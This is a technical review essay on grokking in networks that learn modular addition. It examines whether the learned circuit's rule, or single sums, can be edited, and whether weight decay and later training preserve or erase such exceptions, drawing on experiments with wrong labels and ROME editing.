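
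The Fourier fraction, a new progress measure, is the share of the hidden layer's variation that depends only on *a* + *b*. It rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 in these runs. Even an ideal network reaches only 2/5, because the four waves in the squared expression have sizes ½, ½, 1 and 1, and the useful one, of size 1, contributes 1/(¼ + ¼ + 1 + 1) of the variation.

### Changing the rule

What follows is a derivation from these formulas and not an experimental result. Suppose every sum should go up by *s*. The editor adds a phase of 2π*ks*/*p* at the output for each frequency:

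$$\sum_k\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}+\frac{2\pi ks}{p}\right)=\sum_k\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b+s-c)}{p}\right)$$

The peak moves from *a* + *b* to *a* + *b* + *s* for every pair. In the modulo 7 example, setting *s* to 1 changes the answer to 3 + 6 from 2 to 3 and also shifts the other 48 answers by 1. In the network for modulo 113, changing five angles changes all 12,769 answers. If the goal is to edit the rule, this change is perfect on efficacy and spread.

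The edit gives each answer *c* the output weights that *c* − *s* had before. In Gromov's more general version, changing only the output weights turns *a* + *b* into *F*(*a* + *b*) for any one-to-one function *F*. Gu and colleagues prove that relabeling the inputs or answers in this way leaves the total size of the weights unchanged, so weight decay does not push the network to undo the edit. Relabeled addition is also no harder to learn from scratch. In 30 runs modulo 97, the median accuracy on unseen pairs was 100%, even though the relabeled tables look like noise. In 24 runs on tables without this underlying structure, the networks fitted their training pairs but got almost all other pairs wrong.

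However, the same edit would work on a memorizing network with the same kind of output layer. Shifting its output weights by one would add one to all of its stored answers, so the circuit's generality isn't what makes this rule edit easy. A lookup table would need 12,769 changes where a program needs one, because the table's entries share nothing. Memories in a network share an output layer, so an editor can make any rule change that amounts to relabeling the answers by changing that layer.

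Other rule changes are also hard to make in the general circuit. To add modulo 109, the network would need waves that repeat every 109 steps, but the waves in its input and output weights repeat every 113. No single weight stores the number 113, and changing the five output phases would not change the period. In this respect, the grokked network is more like the fast program with many precomputed constants than the one-line program.

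If a network that adds modulo *p* has separate input weights for its two numbers, an editor can in principle change addition to subtraction just by swapping the second number's weights for *b* with those for *p* − *b*. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly ordinary training makes this change. The researchers trained networks on addition modulo 31 using different learning rules. All the networks that grokked found the same wave algorithm, but some concentrated it in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in a layer, while others spread it over 254. The networks with concentrated circuits then learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been nearly unused. The networks with spread-out circuits held up better when the researchers deleted neurons at random.

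Two circuits can therefore run the same general algorithm and still differ twofold in how fast training changes their rule. Spare neurons seem to account for much of the difference. Training relied on them even though exchanging existing weights would have been enough, so fine-tuning may not find a short edit even when one exists. Because all these circuits were general, the experiment doesn't show whether a memorizing network would have changed more slowly or faster.

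### Changing one sum

Now suppose that only 57 + 80 should change, from 24 to 25. Let the editor choose any strength *A* and any output phase *δ* for each frequency. Writing *d* for *a* + *b* − *c*, the score becomes:

$$g(d)=\sum_k A_k\cos\left(\frac{2\pi kd}{p}+\delta_k\right)$$

The network gives the answer with the highest score, so it picks the *c* that puts *d* at the peak of *g*. Because *g* is the same function for every pair, a peak at *d*\* makes the answer to every sum *a* + *b* − *d*\*. Leaving ties aside, the possible settings of the strengths and phases produce only 113 rules, each of which shifts every sum by its own fixed amount. The only rule that gives 25 for 57 + 80 adds one to every sum.

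Giving the editor more freedom reduces the damage but doesn't solve the problem. Even if the editor can rewrite the output weights freely, 57 + 80 still gets the same scores as the 112 other pairs that add up to 24 if the hidden layer passes on only *a* + *b*. Changing the input weights for 57 as the first number affects all 113 pairs that begin with 57. Changing both sets of weights to relabel the numbers and answers doesn't help either. An addition table is a Latin square, meaning that each answer appears exactly once in every row and column. Relabeling preserves that property, but the exception would put 25 twice in the same row.

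He and colleagues add a correction that might seem to rescue the editor. When a network uses the same input weights for both numbers, its scores don't depend only on *a* + *b* − *c*. Each neuron's useful signal also carries this factor:

$$\cos^2\left(\frac{\theta(a-b)}{2}\right)$$

The factor weakens some frequencies for some pairs and leaves false peaks at 2*a* and 2*b*. For 57 + 80, the false peaks are at 1 and 47. In the idealized network that He and colleagues analyze, the false peaks are half as high as the true one, so the network still gives the right answer.

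The scores now differ between pairs with the same sum, but they still don't isolate a single pair. Adding the same number *t* to both *a* and *b*, and 2*t* to *c*, changes neither *a* − *b* nor *a* + *b* − *c*. So the circuit handles 57 + 80 the same way as 58 + 81, 59 + 82 and every other pair 23 apart, in either order. Any change to the strengths and output phases that alters the answer to 57 + 80 also alters the answers to 225 other pairs.

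An exception therefore needs weights outside the wave pattern. If the network has separate input weights for its two numbers, one extra ReLU neuron is enough. It takes a weight of 1 from 57 as the first number and 1 from 80 as the second, and subtracts 1 from the total. The result is 1 for 57 + 80 and zero for every other pair, including 80 + 57, which needs its own neuron. A strong enough connection from the neuron to the score for 25 produces the exception. In the modulo 7 example, where the right answer leads by 3.5, a connection stronger than 3.5 from a similar neuron would make 3 + 6 give 3.

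This edit has perfect locality, but it works by adding a tiny memorizing circuit next to the general one. Training can produce a similar arrangement, as it did in networks that had learned some deliberately wrong sums. *To Grok or Not to Grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) traced the wrong answers to neurons without regular waves. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) traced them mainly to frequencies other than each neuron's dominant one.

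Adjusting the general circuit's frequencies cannot create an exception for a single input pair, but adding a few weights can, and this leaves the circuit unchanged. If exceptions prove fragile in practice, it is probably because later training removes the added weights or the editing method fails to confine their effect to one pair.

### One symmetric task

These results come from small networks that do a single task with a single circuit, a limit that Nanda and colleagues state. The task is also unusually symmetric, since raising either number by one always raises the answer by one. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this symmetry appears in the statistics of the training examples, and that it lets each frequency develop almost independently early in training. The proof that no single sum can change depends on the same symmetry.

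Some other tasks have the same structure in a less obvious form. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks multiply modulo *p* by turning multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The network can add the exponents with the same kind of waves.

Even for addition, the details of the circuit vary. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier studies in which simple networks used every available frequency, transformers used far fewer, and different training settings led to different mechanisms. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) warns that the places a computation depends on aren't necessarily the places where someone can edit it. Hase and colleagues found something similar for stored facts.

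English plurals lack the symmetry of modular addition. For example, a general circuit for plurals could contain parts that matter only for words ending in "y," and an editor could change those parts without disturbing the rest. A change within the circuit for a less regular task might therefore affect only a small family of inputs, whereas in modular addition a change affects hundreds of pairs or all of them.

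## Why training favors general circuits, and when it abandons them

Whether an exception such as 57 + 80 = 25 lasts depends on how later training changes the added weights and the general circuit. Varma and colleagues explain grokking by comparing how much weight the memorizing and general circuits need. Their theory also predicts when a general circuit survives further training.

### Circuit efficiency

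Once a network answers every training example correctly, it can still lower its training loss by multiplying all its scores by the same factor, which makes its answers more confident. This requires larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Training settles where more confidence would no longer lower the loss by more than it raises the penalty.

A circuit's efficiency is how confident its answers are for a given total weight size. Suppose a network contains a memorizing circuit and a more efficient general circuit, and both answer the training examples correctly. Weakening the memorizing circuit and strengthening the general one can keep the answers equally confident with smaller weights. The total loss can therefore keep falling after the training loss is almost zero, and accuracy on unseen inputs rises once the general circuit becomes the stronger of the two.

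According to Varma and colleagues, three conditions are enough to produce grokking:

1. Both a memorizing circuit and a general circuit can fit the training data.
2. The general circuit is more efficient.
3. The network learns the general circuit more slowly.

They tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables in place of circuits. One table is right everywhere. The other is right on the training examples and confidently wrong on everything else. Training adjusts only the strength of each table, *w*<sub>G</sub> for the general one and *w*<sub>M</sub> for the memorizing one. On an unseen input the right answer scores *w*<sub>G</sub> and a wrong answer scores *w*<sub>M</sub>, so the larger strength wins. The weight penalty is proportional to:

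$$\left(P_G\, w_G^{1/\kappa}\right)^2 + \left(P_M\, w_M^{1/\kappa}\right)^2$$

*P*<sub>G</sub> and *P*<sub>M</sub> are the sizes of the weights each table needs at a strength of 1, and Varma and colleagues set them to 1 and 2. The exponent *κ*, set to 1.2, stands for depth, because doubling every weight in a simple network with *κ* layers multiplies the output by 2<sup>*κ*</sup>. Different starting values made the general table slower to learn.

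The memorizing table dominated at first. The general table began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500, then largely replaced the memorizing one. The loss on unseen inputs fell late, as in grokking. When Varma and colleagues raised *P*<sub>G</sub> to 4, the general table never grew. When they let both tables learn equally fast, the loss on unseen inputs fell along with the training loss.

The final mixture follows from the penalty. At the best setting, a small increase in either strength must cost the same:

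$$P_G^2\, w_G^{2/\kappa-1} = P_M^2\, w_M^{2/\kappa-1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{w_G}{w_M} = \left(\frac{P_M}{P_G}\right)^{2\kappa/(2-\kappa)} = 2^3 = 8$$

The general table ends up eight times as strong, but the memorizing table never disappears. Varma and colleagues prove that if *κ* is 2 or more, the more efficient table completely replaces the other. This difference matters for editing because, in a mixture, the answer to a training example comes from both tables, and an edit may have to override both.

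### The critical dataset size

A general circuit is more efficient than a memorizing one only when the training set is large enough. A memorizing circuit has to store another answer for each new training example, while a general circuit already gives the right answer. As an invented example, suppose that to give equally confident answers, a general circuit needs a squared weight size of 100 and a memorizing circuit needs 0.1 per example. The memorizing circuit then needs less weight below 1,000 examples and more above. Varma and colleagues call this crossing point the critical dataset size. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the critical size stays the same.

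To measure separately how large the weights must be for memorizing and for general solutions, they trained some networks on addition modulo 113 with random answers, which a network can only memorize. They trained others on large datasets with correct answers and checked that the wave algorithm produced more than 95% of the size of their output scores. To give equally confident answers, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, and the general networks did not. Individual runs varied widely, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than general ones.

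### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If a general circuit persists because it is more efficient than memorization, removing training examples should eventually eliminate its advantage. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they generalized perfectly, then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs (3% to 12% of the total). With small enough subsets, accuracy on the omitted pairs fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%. With around 800 to 1,000 pairs, accuracy on the omitted pairs settled at about 70% in some runs.

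They call this reversal ungrokking. Nothing in the subsets contradicted the rule, and the networks had previously trained on every pair they now got wrong. The usual examples of forgetting involve training a network on a new task, but here removing data was enough to cause it.

The strength of weight decay hardly affected final accuracy. When Varma and colleagues plotted accuracy against subset size, the curves for different strengths almost coincided, as they did on most of the other tasks they tried. Weaker weight decay may slow the loss of a general circuit, but it does not change which circuit is more efficient.

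The theory allows a lasting mixture of the two circuits near the critical size. Varma and colleagues looked for one by training 200 new networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least six ended with clear semi-grokking, a late rise to middling accuracy on unseen pairs, such as 83% in one run. Others stayed at a middling level for a long time and then generalized fully. One, trained on 1,532 pairs, stayed at about 55% for 10 million passes through its data, then reached 100% just as its weights suddenly shrank. Varma and colleagues speculate that training had found a more efficient version of the general circuit.

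A new network needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70% accuracy by semi-grokking, while a network that had already generalized could keep that accuracy with less than half as many. This gap suggests general circuits are easier to keep than to find, and Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification. Slow forgetting probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because in their comparisons the networks that started with a general circuit also reached a lower training loss than those that started from random weights.

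The threshold also varies with the network and the training method. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, found that a transformer of width 64 needed about 3,000 pairs to generalize almost perfectly, and one of width 32 needed about 4,000. If that trend continues, narrow fine-tuning should dislodge general circuits less easily in larger models. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, put the threshold at about 25% of all pairs, but they trained for at most 30,000 passes, and grokking takes far longer as data become scarce. They also got networks to generalize from 20% of the pairs through distillation, by training them to match the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked addition with a different modulus.

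### What happens to an edit afterwards

Under the theory, an exception edit is unlikely to survive later training if the data support the rule and don't include the exception. The following calculation is a derivation, not an experimental result. The extra neuron responds only to 57 + 80 and raises the score for 25. If 57 + 80 is missing from the later data, no example activates the neuron, so the training loss produces no gradient to counteract weight decay. With the learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1.0 that Varma and colleagues used, each of the neuron's weights shrinks by 0.1% per step. Its effect depends on its input weights multiplied by its output weight, so the effect halves in about 350 steps. An edit that started twice as strong as necessary would then fail, and the answer would return to 24.

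The original answer, 24, returns because other pairs keep the general circuit in place. In a purely memorizing network, other pairs wouldn't maintain the old entry for 57 + 80, so it would fade along with the edit, and there would be no particular reason for 24 to return. This difference is the clearest reason so far to expect exceptions to be less durable after grokking. Repeating the exception in the later data should protect it, since storing one extra answer takes little capacity.

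Weight decay works much more slowly in typical fine-tuning of language models. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and weight decay of 0.01, both common choices, the same neuron would take about 3.5 million steps to lose half its effect. If an exception disappears during a short fine-tuning run, training on the new examples probably overwrote it.

A general circuit can make rule edits faster or slower. Sager and colleagues took networks that had grokked addition modulo 31 and trained them to add 7 to every sum, or to relabel the sums in a fixed way. The networks learned these rules 2.3 to 6.6 times as fast as new networks did. Both rules need only new output weights. Multiplication needs different hidden features, and the grokked networks learned it more slowly, in 1,800 to 2,020 passes through the data compared with 1,200 for new networks.

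These networks trained on 60% of all pairs. The theory predicts that a network given too few examples of the new rule will memorize them, so the edit won't spread to other pairs. Starting from a general circuit might lower the number of examples needed, as it did for keeping the old rule, but the ungrokking experiments did not test a new rule.

An old rule can also disappear quickly when training moves on to a new one. Singh and colleagues took a network that had grokked one modulus and trained it on another. It soon generalized to the new modulus, but its accuracy on the old one collapsed almost at once. Every input stated the modulus, so the network could in principle have learned both rules. When they used distillation from grokked networks instead, the network learned the new rule and kept nearly perfect accuracy on the old one. Judged as a rule edit, ordinary training had good efficacy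 and spread, but it would fail on locality if the old modulus was supposed to keep working.

A constraint is at similar risk if the fine-tuning dataset is small and narrow and no longer exercises the capability it should preserve. It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Varma and colleagues note that realistic models combine many circuits, each contributing part of an answer, which makes efficiency harder to define. Their experiments also ran for a very long time under strong weight decay, and ordinary fine-tuning may end well before a more efficient circuit replaces the old one.

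### Where other accounts predict something different

The most serious objection to the theory is that networks can grok without weight decay, as in the best-known run by Power and colleagues. Bertolotti and Cazzola describe experiments by Golechha in which networks grokked even under a penalty that pushed their weights to grow. Singh and colleagues also report grokking with growing weights and no weight decay, but they used distillation. Without distillation, their networks needed weight decay to grok within 15,000 passes.

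Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent may favor general circuits in a similar way. Which process is at work matters for editing because, if nothing shrinks unused weights, the extra neuron for 57 + 80 could last indefinitely, even in a network that had grokked.

But general circuits may be less stable without weight decay. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps. Its accuracy on unseen images peaked at around 1 million steps and later fell to about 50%, while its training accuracy stayed perfect. With weight decay, the drop was only slight. They also saw a transformer stop generalizing on modular addition. The training data never changed in these runs, so a shrinking dataset cannot explain the collapse. Lyu,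 Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, constructed a simpler case in which longer training on the same data destroys generalization, because training eventually favors a solution that is wrong for the task. Data that fit the rule may therefore not be enough to preserve a general circuit.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) offer another account in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They propose that a network first fits its examples using the nearly random features it started with, and learns useful features only later. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) extend this idea to replacing features that a network has already learned, in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* They argue that replacement depends on the effective learning rate, which for common training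 methods is the learning rate divided by the size of the weights.

In experiments on modular addition, Lyle and colleagues kept the size of the weights roughly constant and still got rapid grokking. They could also trigger it after several hundred thousand steps by raising the learning rate to 0.01, while 0.001 was too low. Some networks needed weight decay on particular internal settings as well as a high effective learning rate. If this account is right, editing a model with gentle fine-tuning will leave old features largely intact even when the new data no longer support them.

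It also makes it harder to compare a network before and after grokking. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 14 runs with a clear delay, and in all of them the weights were smaller at generalization than at memorization, with a median ratio of 0.42. At the same nominal learning rate, the effective rate would be about 2.4 times higher after grokking. Fine-tuning might change the grokked copy faster simply because its weights are smaller, so a fair experiment has to match effective learning rates.

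In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks to tell whether a few relevant bits in a longer string contained an odd or even number of ones. They describe grokking as a transition in which a sparse group of neurons, whose weights had grown quickly, took over from a dense group in controlling the answer. If general circuits are usually sparse, they should be easier for an editor to locate, and the editor could put exceptions in neurons those circuits don't use.

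Sager and colleagues observed the same concentration in ordinary training on modular addition. The network used the equivalent of about 255 of 256 neurons when it had just memorized its examples, but only 151 to 172 by the time it generalized. They could then remove 62% of the neurons, starting with those that had the smallest output weights, and the network still got more than 90% of unseen pairs right. They could remove only 20% from the spread-out circuits. The room for an added exception therefore depends on both how the network was trained and whether it generalizes.

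## Exceptions written over a learned rule

A network trained on modular addition with some wrong sums in its data can reproduce those sums only by storing them as exceptions to the rule. Such networks are a useful model of exception edits because a general circuit and many stored exceptions share the same weights. The experiments are good evidence about how a rule and its exceptions can share a network, and about which of them training keeps. They are weaker evidence about what happens when an editor adds an exception to a finished circuit, because the wrong sums are in the data from the first training step.

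### A rule and 1,600 exceptions in one network

Doshi and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 97, using 500 hidden neurons that square their input, as in Gromov's construction. They gave random answers to a chosen share of the training pairs, which was 35% in their main example. That training set contained half of all 9,409 pairs, so about 1,600 of its 4,700 sums were wrong. Without weight decay, the network reproduced nearly all the wrong sums and also got nearly every unseen pair right, a result they call coexistence. The wrong sums therefore had excellent efficacy and locality as exceptions to the rule.

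To see which neurons did what, the researchers measured how close each neuron's weights came to a single regular wave. Fourier analysis splits a list of weights *u* into components of different frequencies, with sizes |*ũ*<sub>*k*</sub>|. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is:

$$\text{IPR}(u) = \frac{\sum_k |\tilde u_k|^4}{\left(\sum_k |\tilde u_k|^2\right)^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if one component has all the strength, and 1/*n* if *n* components share it equally. A neuron's IPR is the average of the ratios for its weights from the first number, its weights from the second, and its weights to the answers. Since the general circuit works with waves, its neurons should have high IPRs. The weights of neurons that store individual answers need not be regular, so those neurons should have low IPRs.

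The neurons in the coexistence network formed two groups, one with high IPRs and one with low IPRs. Doshi and colleagues deleted neurons one at a time. When they started with the lowest IPRs, the network gradually stopped reproducing the wrong sums but kept its accuracy on unseen pairs. When they started with the highest, it stopped applying the rule but kept reproducing the wrong sums.

### Which answer wins

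For each wrongly labeled pair, the network's scores had two peaks, one at the label and one at the true sum. The general circuit evidently kept computing the true sum even where the network had learned to answer something else. The strength of weight decay determined which peak was higher:

| Weight decay | Higher peak on wrongly labeled pairs | Final accuracy on unseen pairs | Name of the outcome |
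|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The wrong label | Nearly 100% | Coexistence |
| 5 | Sometimes the label, sometimes the true sum | Nearly 100% | Partial inversion |
| 15 | The true sum, by a wide margin | 100% | Full inversion |
| 20 | Neither, since the network ends up guessing | Chance | Forgetting |

"Inversion" is the unusual case where a network does better on unseen pairs than on its training data. In full inversion, training accuracy settles near 65%, the share of training pairs with correct labels. When there are too few correct examples, the network instead memorizes every label, right or wrong, and never learns the rule.

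With weight decay, the network first learned the rule and the exceptions together. Its training accuracy then dropped suddenly from 100% to about the share of training labels that were correct. By the end of a full-inversion run, it gave the true sum even for pairs that had appeared with wrong answers 2,000 times in training. Repeating an exception in later training data may therefore not preserve it.

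These runs used the AdamW training method with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 15, which shrinks every weight by 15% per step unless the gradient update offsets this. The equivalent figure in the experiments by Varma and colleagues was 0.1%. At a weight decay of 20, the network learned the rule and then lost that too, as its weights shrank toward zero. Only networks that had already learned the rule seemed to collapse in this way, so a general circuit can be more fragile than a memorized one under extreme weight decay.

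Doshi and colleagues found a similar pattern in transformers, in deeper networks and on modular multiplication. However, they mostly trained with squared-error loss. With cross-entropy, the loss based on log probabilities that most other experiments use, inversion occurred only in a narrow range of weight decay.

A network can also stop producing an exception while still storing it in its weights. In the partial-inversion network, deleting the neurons with the highest IPRs made the network reproduce more of the wrong sums, because the rule no longer competed with them. Batch normalization, a layer that rescales each neuron's output, also caused inversion, but by reducing the output of the memorizing neurons without removing them. ROME edits have the opposite problem, since the model gives the new answer but keeps the old one in its weights.

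### What one exception costs

The loss formula suggests why the weight penalty can easily remove a single exception. As a simplified illustration, suppose a network trains on half of the pairs modulo 113, or about 6,384, and one of them is labeled 57 + 80 = 25 instead of 24. The general circuit assigns such a high probability to 24 that this example has a loss of 10. Because the training loss is an average, the example adds only 10/6,384, or about 0.0016, to it. Storing the exception can't lower the training loss by more than that, so the exception persists only if its weights add less than 0.0016 to the weight penalty.

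The extra ReLU neuron that creates an exception gives an idea of the price. A loss of 10 means that 24 leads 25 by about 10 points, so the neuron has to add at least 10 to the score for 25. If both input weights are *s*, the amount subtracted is *s* and the output weight is *t*, the neuron adds *st*, and its squared size is 3*s*² + *t*². The smallest squared size that gives *st* = 10 is 2√3 × 10, or about 35. The penalty is *α*/2 times the squared size, so the exception pays for itself only if:

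$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\times 35 < 0.0016 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha < 0.00009$$

Wang and colleagues, cited earlier on the symmetry of modular addition, tested four values of *α* with 10% of the training answers wrong. With no weight decay, their network memorized everything and got no unseen pairs right. It learned the rule at both 0.0001 and 0.0005, but kept the exceptions only at 0.0001. At 0.001 it failed to train. The estimate has the right order of magnitude partly by luck, because their network and dataset were different and real exceptions can share neurons.

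The estimate would be far off for AdamW, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size. A weak but steady push from one example can therefore maintain the weights that store it. Liu and Lu used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1, about a thousand times the limit calculated above, and their wider networks still fitted many wrong answers.

More training data should make an exception easier to lose, because each example then contributes less to the average loss. In a set of a million examples, a loss of 10 on one example adds only 0.00001 to the average. Doshi and colleagues found results consistent with this, with some exceptions reverting to the true sum even without weight decay when the training set covered most pairs.

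The calculation also shows that weight decay works against an exception to a rule more than against a changed entry in a table. A memorizing network has to store an answer for 57 + 80 in any case, and storing 25 takes about as much weight as storing 24. A network that computes the answer needs no extra weight to produce 24, but it does need extra weight to produce 25 as an exception.

### The rule under thousands of wrong answers

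Stronger tests of locality use more exceptions. Liu and Lu trained ReLU networks on half of the pairs modulo 113, after replacing up to 80% of the training answers with wrong ones. At 80%, the training set had about 1,280 right answers and 5,100 wrong ones. The networks fitted the wrong answers and did badly on unseen pairs, so they seemed not to have learned the rule.

Liu and Lu then filtered each neuron's weights. They found the strongest frequency in its output weights and kept only that frequency in all three lists of weights. The filtered network got nearly every unseen pair right, even when 80% of the labels were wrong. A network built from the removed frequencies mostly reproduced the wrong answers. So the general circuit had formed, but the stored exceptions overrode its answers.

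One could object that the filter supplies the rule itself, since it keeps exactly the kind of wave that solves the task. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, ran a similar test with a control for this. He trained networks of 256 ReLU neurons on 30% of the pairs modulo 97. He then read off each neuron's main frequency and phases and replaced its weights with ideal waves. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1% accuracy, which is chance, so the trained weights must have supplied the rule. The scores on unseen pairs were:

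| Wrong training labels | Trained network | After replacing weights with ideal waves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 92.7% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 98.5% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 95.8% |

The middle column shows poor locality. At 5%, about 140 exceptions came with roughly 480 extra errors on unseen pairs, and at 10%, about 280 exceptions came with nearly 3,000. Each wrong label also replaced a correct one, but losing 140 or 280 correct examples out of 2,800 probably doesn't explain most of the extra errors.

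Doshi and colleagues' networks learned from data with more than ten times as many exceptions as Swaroop's 5% network, yet made almost no errors on unseen pairs. They also had about twice as many neurons, a larger share of the pairs to learn from, and a different loss and activation function. Size seems to be part of the reason for their accuracy. Liu and Lu found that once networks were large enough to fit all the wrong labels, making them larger still either improved accuracy on unseen pairs or left it unchanged. Networks with stronger weight decay had to be larger to fit all the wrong labels. How much exceptions harm a rule therefore depends heavily on the network's capacity to fit them.

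Making a network larger does not always let it learn every exception. Liu and Lu also trained networks that used the same input weights for both numbers. Such a network always gives 57 + 80 and 80 + 57 the same answer, so it could not fit all the random errors at any size. When they assigned the same wrong answer to both orders of a sum, a large enough network fitted all the errors. This architecture makes every exception apply to both orders, which would be useful for some edits and a failure of locality for others.

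### Can an editor cut the exceptions out?

The two groups disagree about whether rule and exceptions occupy separate parts of a network. Doshi and colleagues conclude from their deletions that the two occupy "distinct and independent sub-networks," while Liu and Lu describe them as "deeply entangled at the neuronal level." Liu and Lu tried to recover the hidden rule by keeping only the neurons with the highest IPRs. They also tried selecting neurons by the largest effect each could have on the output, a score that requires no knowledge of waves. Both methods helped when few labels were wrong, but neither worked nearly as well as the frequency filter. Even filtering the selected neurons worked less well than filtering the whole network.

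The results disagree partly because the deletions had different goals. Doshi and colleagues started with a network that already got nearly all unseen pairs right, and showed they could remove its exceptions without losing that accuracy. Liu and Lu started with networks whose exceptions had overwhelmed the rule, and tried to restore it. That is harder if nearly every neuron holds both part of the rule and some stored errors, because deleting a neuron removes both. The networks also differed, with squared inputs in one case and ReLU in the other.

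The separation was incomplete even in the networks that Doshi and colleagues studied. With little or no weight decay, the low-IPR neurons also helped to cancel the unwanted waves that squaring produces. Deleting them affected the loss but hardly changed the top-ranked answer, so an editor who checked only accuracy would miss this side effect.

The exceptions seem to depend on finer details of the weights than the rule does. When Liu and Lu replaced ReLU with squaring after training, the network reproduced fewer of the wrong labels in its training data, while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed the same or improved. They also tested a transformer that had fitted all its training labels. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output weights raised its accuracy on unseen pairs from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut the share of wrong labels it reproduced from 100% to 36.8%.

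A transformer trained on ordinary addition with some wrong answers instead computed much of the true answer to the mislabeled sums, then replaced it with the memorized one. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained this four-layer model on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of them wrong. They decoded the vectors at every layer as if they were the final ones and looked at the first digit of each answer. On the wrongly labeled sums, the next-to-last layer gave the true digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10%. In the last layer, those figures were roughly 0% and 100%.

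Du and colleagues found that existing neurons kept their broad patterns of activity after memorization, with small deviations for particular sums. They found no separate store of exceptions. One neuron's output for 3536 + 4028 was 2.07 before the network memorized the wrong answer, 6108, and 0.18 afterwards. When the researchers restored the neuron outputs from before memorization, accuracy on unseen sums was 100% and the network stopped giving most of the memorized wrong answers.

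In a second task, questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" required the network to identify the mentor first. Erasing the mentor's identity from the internal vectors also made memorized wrong answers less likely, even though a memorized answer doesn't require that step. If exceptions build on the rule's intermediate results, a later edit to the rule could break them too.

### Exceptions that arrive after the rule

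The addition experiment is also closer to an edit in its timing. By step 4,000, the network in Du and colleagues' study gave the true answer for nearly all the wrongly labeled sums, although it had never seen those answers. It began memorizing the wrong answers only after step 5,000. The network had therefore already learned the rule when training added about 2,000 exceptions to it, and by the end it was nearly perfect on both the exceptions and unseen sums. But the wrong labels had some influence on the weights from the start. The order isn't universal either, since Liu and Lu's networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than right ones early in training.

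*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) varied the training order in a task where most items followed a rule and some were exceptions. Compared with networks trained on a mix of both, networks that learned the rule first did 7 percentage points better on exceptions and 2 points worse on items that followed the rule. Networks that learned the exceptions first did 13 points worse on them. Networks could therefore still learn exceptions after learning the rule, but later training on the rule eroded exceptions they had already learned.

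Rare exceptions seem to be the most vulnerable to being pulled back toward a learned rule. In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (2026), networks learned a smooth curve with some exceptional points. When 2.5% of the data were exceptions, predictions for them first moved toward the right values, then fell back strongly toward the curve, and finally recovered. When 40% were exceptions, this fallback almost disappeared. Someone editing a model usually adds very few exceptions, and testing them during the fallback would give a different result from testing them before or after it.

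All these networks learned their exceptions through ordinary training. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* instead used ROME to insert them into a finished network. A two-layer transformer learned three different circular orders of the same 2,048 items from statements such as which item comes two places clockwise from another. It also answered 94% to 99% of questions about relations that it could only infer, so it had learned more than a list. The researchers then changed one fact about one circle, moving the answer one to four places from the right item. Accuracy on facts about a second circle, which the editing method tried to protect, fell as follows:

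| Distance of the new answer from the right one | Average fall in accuracy on the protected facts |
|---|---|
| 1 place | 2 points |
| 2 places | 67 points |
| 3 places | 75 points |
| 4 places | 75 points |

The network's internal vectors for the items had formed a ring, and edits over a longer distance distorted it more. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Llama 3 8B. Edits such as making August, instead of September, the month eight months after January distorted the ring of months and lowered scores on a general reasoning test. Both effects grew with the distance between the new month and the correct one.

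If distance matters in the same way for modular addition, replacing 24 with 25 could be difficult. The relevant distance is the one the circuit uses, which differs from distance on the number line. By the earlier formula for the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, 25 scores about −2 for 57 + 80, compared with 5 for 24 and 1.4 for 32. An exception that changed the answer to 32 would have to overcome a difference of 3.6, compared with about 7 for 25.

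These results are the strongest evidence that exception edits can severely damage a general circuit, but they don't show that generality causes the damage. Edits that corrected the network's own mistakes, and so agreed with the rule, also lowered performance on the protected facts by about 22 points. Much of the damage may therefore come from using ROME on such a small network. There was also no memorizing network for comparison. The single-neuron construction for modular addition shows that an exception can leave all other sums intact, so the damage isn't inevitable.

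Ordinary training can add thousands of exceptions to a general circuit, so on present evidence adding them is not the main difficulty. Their effect on the model's other answers ranges from almost none to disastrous, depending on the network's size, the number of exceptions and the editing method. The most likely weakness is that the exceptions won't last, because the circuit keeps computing the true answer and weight decay acts against whatever overrides it.

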